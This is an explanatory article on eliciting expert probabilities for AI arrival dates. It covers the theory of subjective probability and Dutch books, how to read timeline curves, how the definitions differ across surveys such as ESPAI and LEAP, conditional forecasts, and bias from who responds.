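# How Expert Judgement Is Used to Put Probabilities on AI Timelines

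## Probabilities for an arrival date, and why experts are asked

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined level of ability, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Officials, investors and heads of AI laboratories use timelines to decide how soon to prepare for such systems. There are no past arrivals of advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency, so most timelines rely at least partly on the judgement of people who may have relevant knowledge, such as AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters. Researchers collect these judgements as numbers, such as a 10% chance of arrival by 2030. The practice draws on the philosophical theory of probability as degree of belief, and on methods that government agencies developed for questioning experts about reactor accidents and air pollution when there wasn't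 enough data.

### A probability for something that happens once

The most familiar probabilities are frequencies. An insurer can count how many drivers of a certain age had an accident last year and quote that share as a new customer's risk. Finite frequentism holds that the probability is this share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the trouble this view has with unrepeated events, known as the "problem of the single case". A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair, and nobody can rerun the 2020 US presidential election to count how often each candidate wins. The first arrival of a given level of AI also happens only once. One could count successes in a wider class, such as all ambitious technologies that engineers have attempted, but the share then depends on which attempts are included.

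The alternative is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied this number to behaviour by defining it as a price. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI reaches the defined level by the end of 2035, and nothing otherwise. A person whose probability is 30% regards $30 as the fair price and is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount. Because she must be ready to do either at the price she names, she gains nothing by naming one above or below what she believes the ticket is worth.

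A forecaster's betting prices must be consistent with one another if she is to avoid a certain loss. Suppose she puts 60% on arrival by 2040 and also 60% on no arrival by 2040. She would pay $60 for each of two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, and so lose $20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is a Dutch book, and de Finetti called degrees of belief incoherent if they leave a person open to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that, with some restrictions on the bets allowed, nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms.

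For timelines, the most useful consequence is that a later date cannot have a lower probability than an earlier one, because AI that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. She would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI arrives by 2030, and sell the same kind of ticket on 2035 for $25, which leaves her down $5. If AI arrives by 2030, she collects $100 and owes $100. If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, she owes $100 and collects nothing. If it comes later or never, neither ticket pays. She loses at least $5 in every case. Real respondents do make this mistake. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) excluded some answers from 7 of its 164 completed questionnaires for faults such as blanks and dates in the wrong order.

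It is debatable how much this argument proves. An incoherent forecaster may never meet a bookmaker, or may decline to bet, and so may never lose money. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher to whom the argument goes back, objected to incoherence for a different reason. Such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, which Ramsey thought absurd. Bets on advanced AI also have a practical problem, since its arrival might change what the winnings are worth to the winner. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not she would ever place it.

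Coherent probabilities aren't necessarily good ones. One forecaster can give a 1% chance of arrival by 2040 and another 99%, and both can be perfectly coherent, because coherence doesn't require probabilities to match anything in the world. Ramsey proposed judging degrees of belief by frequencies. In his example, the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen is now called calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of many events, about 70% of them will occur.

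### Reading a timeline as a curve

A forecaster's full belief about when an event will happen is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. A probability for a single year leaves out most of this. The table below shows points on the curves of two invented forecasters, Ines and Tomas, as of December 2026.

| By the end of | Ines | Tomas |
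|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | under 1% |
| 2029 | 10% | 1% |
| 2033 | 28% | 10% |
| 2038 | 50% | 50% |
| 2044 | 64% | 90% |
| 2050 | 75% | 97% |
| 2075 | 90% | 99% |

Ines's median date, the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance, is 2038. Her 10% point is 2029 and her 90% point is 2075. Her probability for a span of years is the difference between two entries, which is 18% for the years 2030 to 2033. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will never reach the level, her curve flattens out at 95% instead of reaching 100%.

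Surveys usually ask for only a few points on the curve. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked each respondent for the years at which the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and accepted any year up to 5000 or "never". People who report on timelines prefer the median to the mean because a single answer of 5000 can make the mean decades later, and an answer of "never" can't be averaged.

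Tomas and Ines have the same median date, but Ines gives ten times as high a probability of arrival in the next three years. A headline that quoted only medians would make them appear to agree. Suppose a ministry could build a safeguard in those three years, and the safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is above 5%. The ministry should start now if it uses Ines's curve and wait if it uses Tomas's. Ines also gives a 36% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2044, while Tomas gives 10%.

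The passage of time also affects them differently. Suppose 2029 ends without the event and neither has learned anything else. Conditioning, the standard rule for updating, removes the possibilities that have failed and rescales the rest. Ines's probability for arrival by the end of 2038 becomes (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%, and her median moves later, to roughly the end of 2040. Tomas's becomes (50 − 1) / (100 − 1), or 49.5%, and his median hardly moves. A forecaster's median date may therefore slip by a couple of years without any change of opinion.

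### What experts can add

Anybody can hold a subjective probability. In the philosopher Haim Gaifman's account, a person treats someone else as an expert on an event if, on learning that the expert's probability for it is x, she adopts x as her own. In symbols, P(A | pr(A) = x) = x, where P is the person's probability and pr the expert's. People do this with weather forecasters, who have long records of being about right. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that experts necessarily lack a track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Gaifman's rule also gives no single answer when several experts disagree.

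Experts are presumably asked because of what they know about present systems and the obstacles ahead. Analysts can plot test scores and computing power, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, observes that other aspects of progress are harder to quantify and that experts' beliefs can help there. Many people also make predictions without being asked. By 2018, AI Impacts, a project that studies the consequences of advanced AI, had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality. Asking everyone the same question, with answers given as probabilities, lets readers compare such opinions.

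US regulators had faced this problem earlier. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers formally questioning experts when, among other conditions, data are not reasonably obtainable, uncertainties are large, or more than one conceptual model fits the available data. The date of advanced AI meets all three conditions. The white paper notes that experts who give probabilities have run no new experiment, so their answers describe the state of knowledge at one moment and cannot reduce the uncertainty. The experts do provide numbers in place of words such as "likely" or "rare", which people interpret very differently, and a record of the reasoning behind those numbers.

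Experts can still disagree widely after careful questioning. In a study of fine-particle air pollution, twelve experts each gave a distribution for the effect of exposure on mortality, and the EPA compared the results with two estimates taken directly from epidemiological studies. The central estimates of the deaths that a new standard would prevent in 2020 ranged from about 1,200 to 12,700. Those experts had years of data on exposed populations, whereas AI forecasters have no comparable data.

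Some critics think that in such conditions the numbers do harm. The American Bar Association, commenting on federal rules in 2003, argued that where the underlying science is too uncertain, eliciting probabilities from experts risks a false sense of precision, and that agencies should do it sparingly. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warned against treating the method as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some people's knowledge gives a basis for prediction from topics on which nobody's does. It is not obvious which kind of topic the arrival of advanced AI is. Researchers plainly know things about current systems that bear on the next few years, but it is much less clear that this knowledge supports predictions as far ahead as 2050. The charge of false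 precision seems strongest against a single quoted date, and weaker against a curve as wide as Ines's, which at least shows how much is unknown.

### Surveys, elicitations and models

Published dates for advanced AI come from quite different procedures, though press reports tend to call them all expert forecasts. In an opinion survey, the organisers ask many people the same questions and report the spread of their answers. The survey is meant to describe a population, such as the authors at a conference, so it matters how the organisers drew the sample and how many people replied.

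A structured elicitation tries to get the best judgement that a few well-chosen people can give. The EPA reserves the term for exercises that have at least an unambiguous question, a formal protocol to counter known biases, a body of evidence given to all the experts, a procedure for turning judgements into probabilities (typically with an independent interviewer), and a numerical result. The question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who knew the whole past and future could answer it without asking what it meant. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires similar steps but also allows quicker versions, down to a "minimal assessment", because the full procedure takes so much time.

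Organisers of an elicitation choose experts to cover the range of credible views, so the number of experts who favour a theory is weak evidence that it is true. If four of five experts favour one theory, that does not mean it has an 80% chance of being true.

A forecasting model calculates a date from other quantities, such as growth in the computing power that developers use to train AI and an assumption about how much of it advanced AI will need. Such a model still relies on expert judgement for its assumptions.

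The best-known exercises on AI timelines count as surveys under the EPA's standard. Müller and Bostrom emailed people a link to an online form with four questions about AI and three about the respondent, kept short to get more replies. They first asked which research approaches might contribute most, partly to make people think about what such AI would involve before naming a year, but no interviewer probed the answers. The resulting median is useful as a measure of opinion among those who replied, but it is weaker evidence about the date itself than the word "expert" suggests.

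### From Michie's poll to standing panels

Formal elicitation grew out of the decision theory of the early 1950s, and the EPA first tried it in the late 1970s, on the health effects of ozone. Polling of AI researchers began a little earlier. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, calls it "by far the earliest expert survey". Little else is on record about the poll, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran it.

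The next surveys that Gruetzemacher and colleagues count start in 2006, when the organisers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, had participants answer multiple-choice questions on a wireless voting device. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people on paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence and followed up by email. Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 participants at a 2011 conference for the years at which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. Müller and Bostrom used the same format in their 2012 and 2013 survey, which drew 170 replies from about 550 invitations.

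These early samples were small, and Coefficient Giving observes that the respondents to most such surveys were often either not AI scientists or already enthusiasts for human-level AI. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues instead surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 352 responses. This was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), as it is now called, which its organisers have repeated several times. Toby Walsh's survey, published in 2018, compared AI and robotics specialists with ordinary readers of an online article.

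When the median changes between rounds of a repeated survey, the cause may be that different people replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose first results the Forecasting Research Institute published in November 2025, questions the same panel repeatedly. Sarma and colleagues explain that this lets researchers follow how each member's beliefs change, and may in time help show who revises them well as new evidence comes in.

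## Defining the event to be forecast

Two forecasters who give different dates may have different events in mind. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap is odd, because occupations would seem to consist of tasks.

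### Five definitions

The event in ESPAI's main question is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The tasks include manual work. The researchers told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

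Other surveys have used the label HLMI for easier events. Müller and Bostrom defined it as machine intelligence able to do most human jobs no worse than a typical person does them. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) deliberately chose a stricter standard in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 round of ESPAI. They noted that surveys with an easier standard should give earlier dates, other things being equal. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, HLMI means machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. A chart of "HLMI medians" across these surveys would therefore mix three different events.

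ESPAI's alternative description of the event is full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when it is possible to build machines that, without human help, would do the work better than people and at lower cost, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. The instructions about juries and feasibility apply here too.

LEAP's definition of AGI uses more numerical thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey wave of April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would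 agree that such a system exists. Confusingly, a footnote to the same post describes the event as a commercial system beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires higher-quality work.

The last two definitions come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes a model of AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has roughly arrived when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition. Using 1% of a present-day AI company's computing power, a SAR would match a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one at "research taste", which means choosing experiments and learning from them. It must also be able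 to take over all the company's coding using 5%.

This is an easier target than the group's earlier one. The *Takeoff Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025, required a SAR to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. The current definition drops the requirement that the AI researchers be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Any change in the group's SAR date between the two versions is therefore partly due to the change in definition.

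Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In the model, this means that with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but half of the country's AI computing power must be enough for any tenth of them. The term comes from the post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. Its author later conceded that the original definition left too much open, and now means that an employer would strictly prefer the AI to any human expert, apart from narrow experience specific to the job. The post suggests that SAR probably requires less than TED-AI, because TED-AI has to make up for every deficiency relative to people, including in vision.

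| | Which tasks | How good | At what cost | Feasible or deployed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Feasible | Nobody named |
| FAOL | Every occupation, including physical ones | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Feasible; the machines need not exist yet | Nobody named |
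| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour | On sale | A majority of the panel |
| SAR | AI research, including coding | Equal to a staff of top researchers | 1% of the company's computing power for research taste, 5% for coding | Exists, perhaps only inside a company | Nobody named; the test is a hypothetical choice |
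| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least equal to top experts | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of remote jobs | Exists; nobody need adopt it | Nobody named |

Small differences between the definitions in this table can shift the forecast dates by years. A system that did all office work superbly could count as AGI for LEAP but would fall short of HLMI if it cost three times as much as human workers or couldn't wire a house. The definitions also differ in whether the human standard is fixed. LEAP compares AI with professionals as they were in 2025, and the AI Futures Project imagines its systems in the present day. ESPAI gives no reference year for its "human workers", who may get better at their jobs by using AI.

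Some disagreements remain after allowing for definitions. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas LEAP's experts had given a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century. TED-AI has the higher standard of quality, so if anything it should come later. Unlike LEAP's AGI, it doesn't have to be on sale or win a panel's vote, but those requirements could hardly explain a gap of two decades. Lifland and colleagues also had about six months more evidence, but their disagreement with the panel seems to be mostly about how fast AI will improve.

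### Feasibility and adoption

ESPAI's questions concern what machines could do, although readers often take a timeline as a forecast of when society will change. For its individual tasks, such as folding laundry, the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. FAOL is also defined by feasibility, so it could arrive before anyone lost a job to it.

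Specialists misread the definition of full automation of labour (FAOL) too. Sarma and colleagues say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The mistake is understandable, since the phrase sounds like a description of an economy with no human workers.

Other forecasts concern AI's effects. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, defined as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Grace and colleagues point out that AI might transform the economy without being general. A general system could also fail to transform the economy if firms are slow to buy it or governments restrict its use. LEAP's definition of AGI falls between the two kinds of event, because it requires a company to offer the system for sale but doesn't require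 anyone to buy it.

HLMI and FAOL dates are estimates of when automation becomes feasible, so a labour ministry that wants to know when jobs will disappear would need to add its own estimate of how long adoption takes after that. Even LEAP's condition of commercial availability could be met too late for an official worried about AI companies automating their own research, since a company might use a SAR internally for months before selling anything like it.

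### The gap between tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in all three rounds of ESPAI for which Grace and colleagues give both dates.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation better and more cheaply. The probability of FAOL by a given year should then be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. A single forecaster who gave the ESPAI medians for both would be incoherent. Individual respondents did not necessarily make this mistake, because the organisers randomly assigned some people to the HLMI question (1,714 answers in 2023) and others to the FAOL question (774 answers). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar beliefs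 on average, so the most likely source of such a large difference is what each group was given to read and answer.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possibility is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded. Such effects appear elsewhere in the survey, where people asked for probabilities at fixed years gave later HLMI dates than people asked for years at fixed probabilities. That effect can't explain the gap, however, because half of each group answered in each format.

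A missing assumption may also contribute to the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but a rough calculation suggests that its effect is too small to explain the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people asked about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes, which would make their dates later. The HLMI forecast was 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047, so it was probably around 30% for 2037, while the FAOL forecast for 2037 was only 10%. For disruption to explain the whole difference, the FAOL group would have to believe that it would remove about two-thirds of the chance of success within fourteen years, and few people are likely to be that pessimistic.

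The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen, so they had a particularly difficult job in mind when they reached FAOL. The people asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured more typical tasks.

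Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia put a 50% chance of HLMI at 30 years away, but a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher at 109 years. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 years and about 124. HLMI covers every task, including those that make up AI research, so the anomaly appears even when respondents consider a single occupation. Asking about an occupation didn't always produce a late date, since both groups expected automated truck driving in 10 or 11 years. Researchers seem to have thought their own job was exceptionally hard to automate, and perhaps didn't think of it when answering the HLMI question.

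Respondents may also see an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon performs operations, but also takes responsibility for patients and decides what needs doing. Or respondents may have drifted into judging adoption instead of feasibility, as Sarma and colleagues did. Both explanations fit the direction of the gap, but the survey didn't ask people what they had imagined. An experiment could add or remove each feature separately, for example by giving the FAOL group the assumption about disruption and leaving out the questions about particular jobs.

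Another question in the 2023 survey gave a result close to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This result gives the HLMI date some support, but it covers separate research areas and is weak evidence about whether machines could do whole jobs.

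Most reports of the survey quote only 2047, which hides the problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers to both questions, weighting them equally. On this basis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* quotes this result alongside an offer to bet against people with much shorter timelines. Pooling avoids choosing the more convenient answer, but the resulting date is a compromise between two descriptions of the event and doesn't show which one respondents understood better.

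### Conditions attached to a forecast

Many published dates are conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else is true. To turn one into an ordinary probability, a reader needs the chance that the assumption holds and the probability of arrival if it fails. With A for arrival by some date and C for the condition:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

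Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a reader takes this to mean a 70% chance by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, and gives SAR only a 10% chance in that case, her overall probability is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 55%. Because the forecast is conditional, Lifland and colleagues can also call for an industry-wide pause in the same post without contradicting themselves.

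ESPAI's assumption about scientific activity is harder to apply. A nuclear war would clearly break it, but it is less clear whether a treaty pausing AI research would count as a "major negative disruption", particularly to a respondent who favoured the treaty. Two respondents could therefore give the same HLMI date while making different assumptions about politics.

LEAP's dates are conditional on the event happening at all. Its panellists first gave the probability that a majority of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then said when they would expect this if it does happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median, and a reader could easily mistake it for the year by which experts think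 AGI is as likely as not.

Suppose one forecaster had given all these answers. Anything that happens by 2050 also happens before 2100, so the second term of the formula is zero. Her chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. For 2039 it is 20%, and for 2065 it is 60%. Her unconditional median is the year at which the conditional probability reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so interpolating between 2050 and 2065 gives a median of about 2057. Dropping the words "if it happens before 2100" would make her median appear to be 2050, about seven years too early.

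However, no such forecaster exists, because each figure is a median over the panel and a different person may be in the middle each time. Suppose three panellists give AGI before 2100 a 50%, 80% and 95% chance. If it does happen by then, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of happening by 2050. The medians of these two sets of answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panel's actual median for 2050 is 25%, found by first multiplying each person's two answers, which gives 25%, 16% and about 86%, and then taking the median.

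Conditional dates can also make a sceptic seem to expect AGI soon. Someone who doubts that present methods can produce AGI might give it only a 10% chance of arriving this century, but still say 2035 when asked for the date if it does arrive. If present methods turn out to be enough, there is little reason to expect a long wait.

### Vague terms and measurable milestones

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term "AGI" in its forecasts because people define it so differently, though it still uses the word loosely for a group of milestones. AI companies' predictions have a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by then. The author had to supply a more precise version before anyone could say what would prove it false, and gave that version a probability of around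 6%. The author gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but asks for clearer definitions and for intermediate predictions that people could check earlier.

Even ESPAI's careful wording does not fully pass the clairvoyance test. Someone who knew the whole future would still have to ask whether "better than human workers" means better than the average worker or the best one, and might also ask whether one obscure task that machines still did badly would delay HLMI. LEAP's percentages remove some of this uncertainty, and its panel vote gives the question a definite answer, even if one disagrees with the panel's judgement.

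Forecasts of measurable milestones can give early feedback, which a forecast of AGI by 2050 cannot. The research organisation METR estimates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. LEAP's panellists forecast when the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. They also forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, for which the experts' median was 3.4 hours. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress panellists expected by December had already happened.

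The usual objection to defining the event by a test is that the test may measure something other than what people care about. METR's tasks are in software, and even the AI Futures Project, which bases much of its model on them, calls benchmarks only a proxy for real-world abilities. An AI system could finish eight-hour coding tasks and still be unable to run a research programme. Exact thresholds can also separate systems with similar effects. A system that ran at six times the cost of human labour would fail LEAP's definition, but it would change the world almost as much as one that ran at five times the cost.

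SAR shows how hard it is to define an event that is both precise and relevant. Its definition addresses what matters for the speed of AI research and includes exact computing budgets, but the test compares AI researchers with a company staffed only by the best humans, working without AI. No company is likely to run that comparison, so even after the forecast date has passed, forecasters could disagree about whether SAR had arrived.

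## Who is asked and what each group answers

In February 2026 the median attendee of a summit on AI safety gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In April and May the median LEAP expert named 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The two groups may have had different systems in mind, but their members also differ greatly. A respondent may give an early date because she has seen systems that others haven't, because she chose her career in the belief that AI would soon succeed, or because her employer benefits when people expect AI to succeed soon.

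### Authors at AI conferences

For the 2016 round of ESPAI, the organisers wrote to all 1,634 researchers who published papers at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. The 2022 round used the same two conferences and drew 738 replies. In 2023 the organisers added four venues, wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers contacted every author whose address they could find, so they didn't have to judge who counted as an expert.

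Someone who has published a paper at NeurIPS has shown that they can do research on some part of AI. NeurIPS authors know, at least in their own area, which methods have disappointed and which problems were easier than expected. But few specialise in the survey's question, and in 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. NeurIPS authors may also be more hopeful than other technically trained people, since Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

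The respondents' combined date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. A real change of opinion is the more likely cause, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The four venues added in 2023 could also have brought in people with different views, but Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, so even the survey's newest answers are two years old.

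*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of a similar population. It drew 524 replies from 2,652 invitations, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The researchers also resurveyed 49 people who had answered in 2016, and found that their combined forecast for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, and a handful of respondents who became much more doubtful could have produced it.

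### Response rates and the people who don't reply

In 2023, 15% of the people whom the organisers contacted took the survey, compared with 17% in 2022 and about 21% in 2016. This is fairly normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. But a normal response rate can leave room for a large error. ESPAI's combined forecast is an average of individual curves, so the average for all the authors contacted would be:

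P(all) = 0.15 × P(respondents) + 0.85 × P(non-respondents)

Respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2047. If the non-respondents would have averaged 40%, the average for everyone would be 41.5%. The combined forecast rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047. At that rate, the average for everyone would reach 50% about four years after 2047, or later still if the curve flattens.

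A larger sample reduces the random error in an average, but if the people who reply differ from those who don't, it doesn't reduce the resulting bias. AI Impacts compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. Grace and colleagues note that the confidence interval around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, and that individual forecasts did not become more alike.

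A reader of Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. The organisers had tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. They also offered payment, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have left because later questions annoyed them. In 2022, only 73% finished.

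The organisers also looked up demographic details for many non-respondents. Most groups replied at similar rates, but women replied at about 66% of the average rate. Women were around a tenth of the people contacted, so they made up roughly 6.6% of respondents. Even if women's average probability for a given year were ten percentage points lower than men's, correcting their share would change the overall figure by only about a third of a point. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and tend to expect HLMI earlier, so correcting for them would make the survey's date slightly earlier.

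Opinions are harder to check than demographics. AI Impacts says AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents reported a strong interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many of them could be safety researchers. Among respondents who had thought little about these effects, the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was still 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the survey's results on risk, but weaker evidence about the dates, since a person can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it.

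Some researchers presumably refuse because they think the exercise is misguided. Based on a very small informal poll, AI Impacts thought this might account for around 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. If these people would have averaged 30% for HLMI by 2047, and everyone else would have matched the respondents' 50%, the overall figure would be 48.3%, which supports AI Impacts' view that the effect is small. The results would be seriously biased only if the much larger number of people who ignored the email for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, also held different views from the respondents. That is possible, but the checks give no sign of it.

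### Knowing AI and forecasting it

A more basic objection, which would remain even if everyone had responded, is that publishing papers on AI is a different skill from predicting its progress. Grace and colleagues accept this, describing their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and citing research in which subject specialists forecast poorly. The date of HLMI also depends on matters outside a researcher's training, such as how much investors will spend and what governments will allow. Respondents disagreed widely on many questions, so most of them must be far from the truth. Changes of wording that should hardly matter also moved the combined dates by decades.

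The usual reply is that outsiders don't know what AI companies are building. For example, when LEAP's panellists forecast time horizons in April 2026, an Anthropic employee who had worked with the Mythos preview could have started from a higher figure than the published record. Someone with only general forecasting skill can extend a published trend, but will be late to learn of a new method that changes it.

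Some experts have more inside knowledge than others. A university researcher who publishes at NeurIPS may know no more about a company's unreleased models than a well-read outsider does. Inside knowledge may help experts forecast the next year or two of progress, but it goes out of date and helps much less with 2047. For a distant date, the researcher's advantage is mostly an understanding of why particular problems are hard, and it is uncertain whether that helps more than practice in forecasting. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

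### People who attend conferences on AGI

Some conferences are specifically for people who want to build or study AGI. Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much including these people changes the results, because its 170 respondents came from four separate groups.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
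| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Only the AGI group had a median as early as 2040, the year people often quote as the survey's result. Its members replied at a much higher rate than any other group, so they were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. With each group weighted equally, the average of the four medians is 2047.

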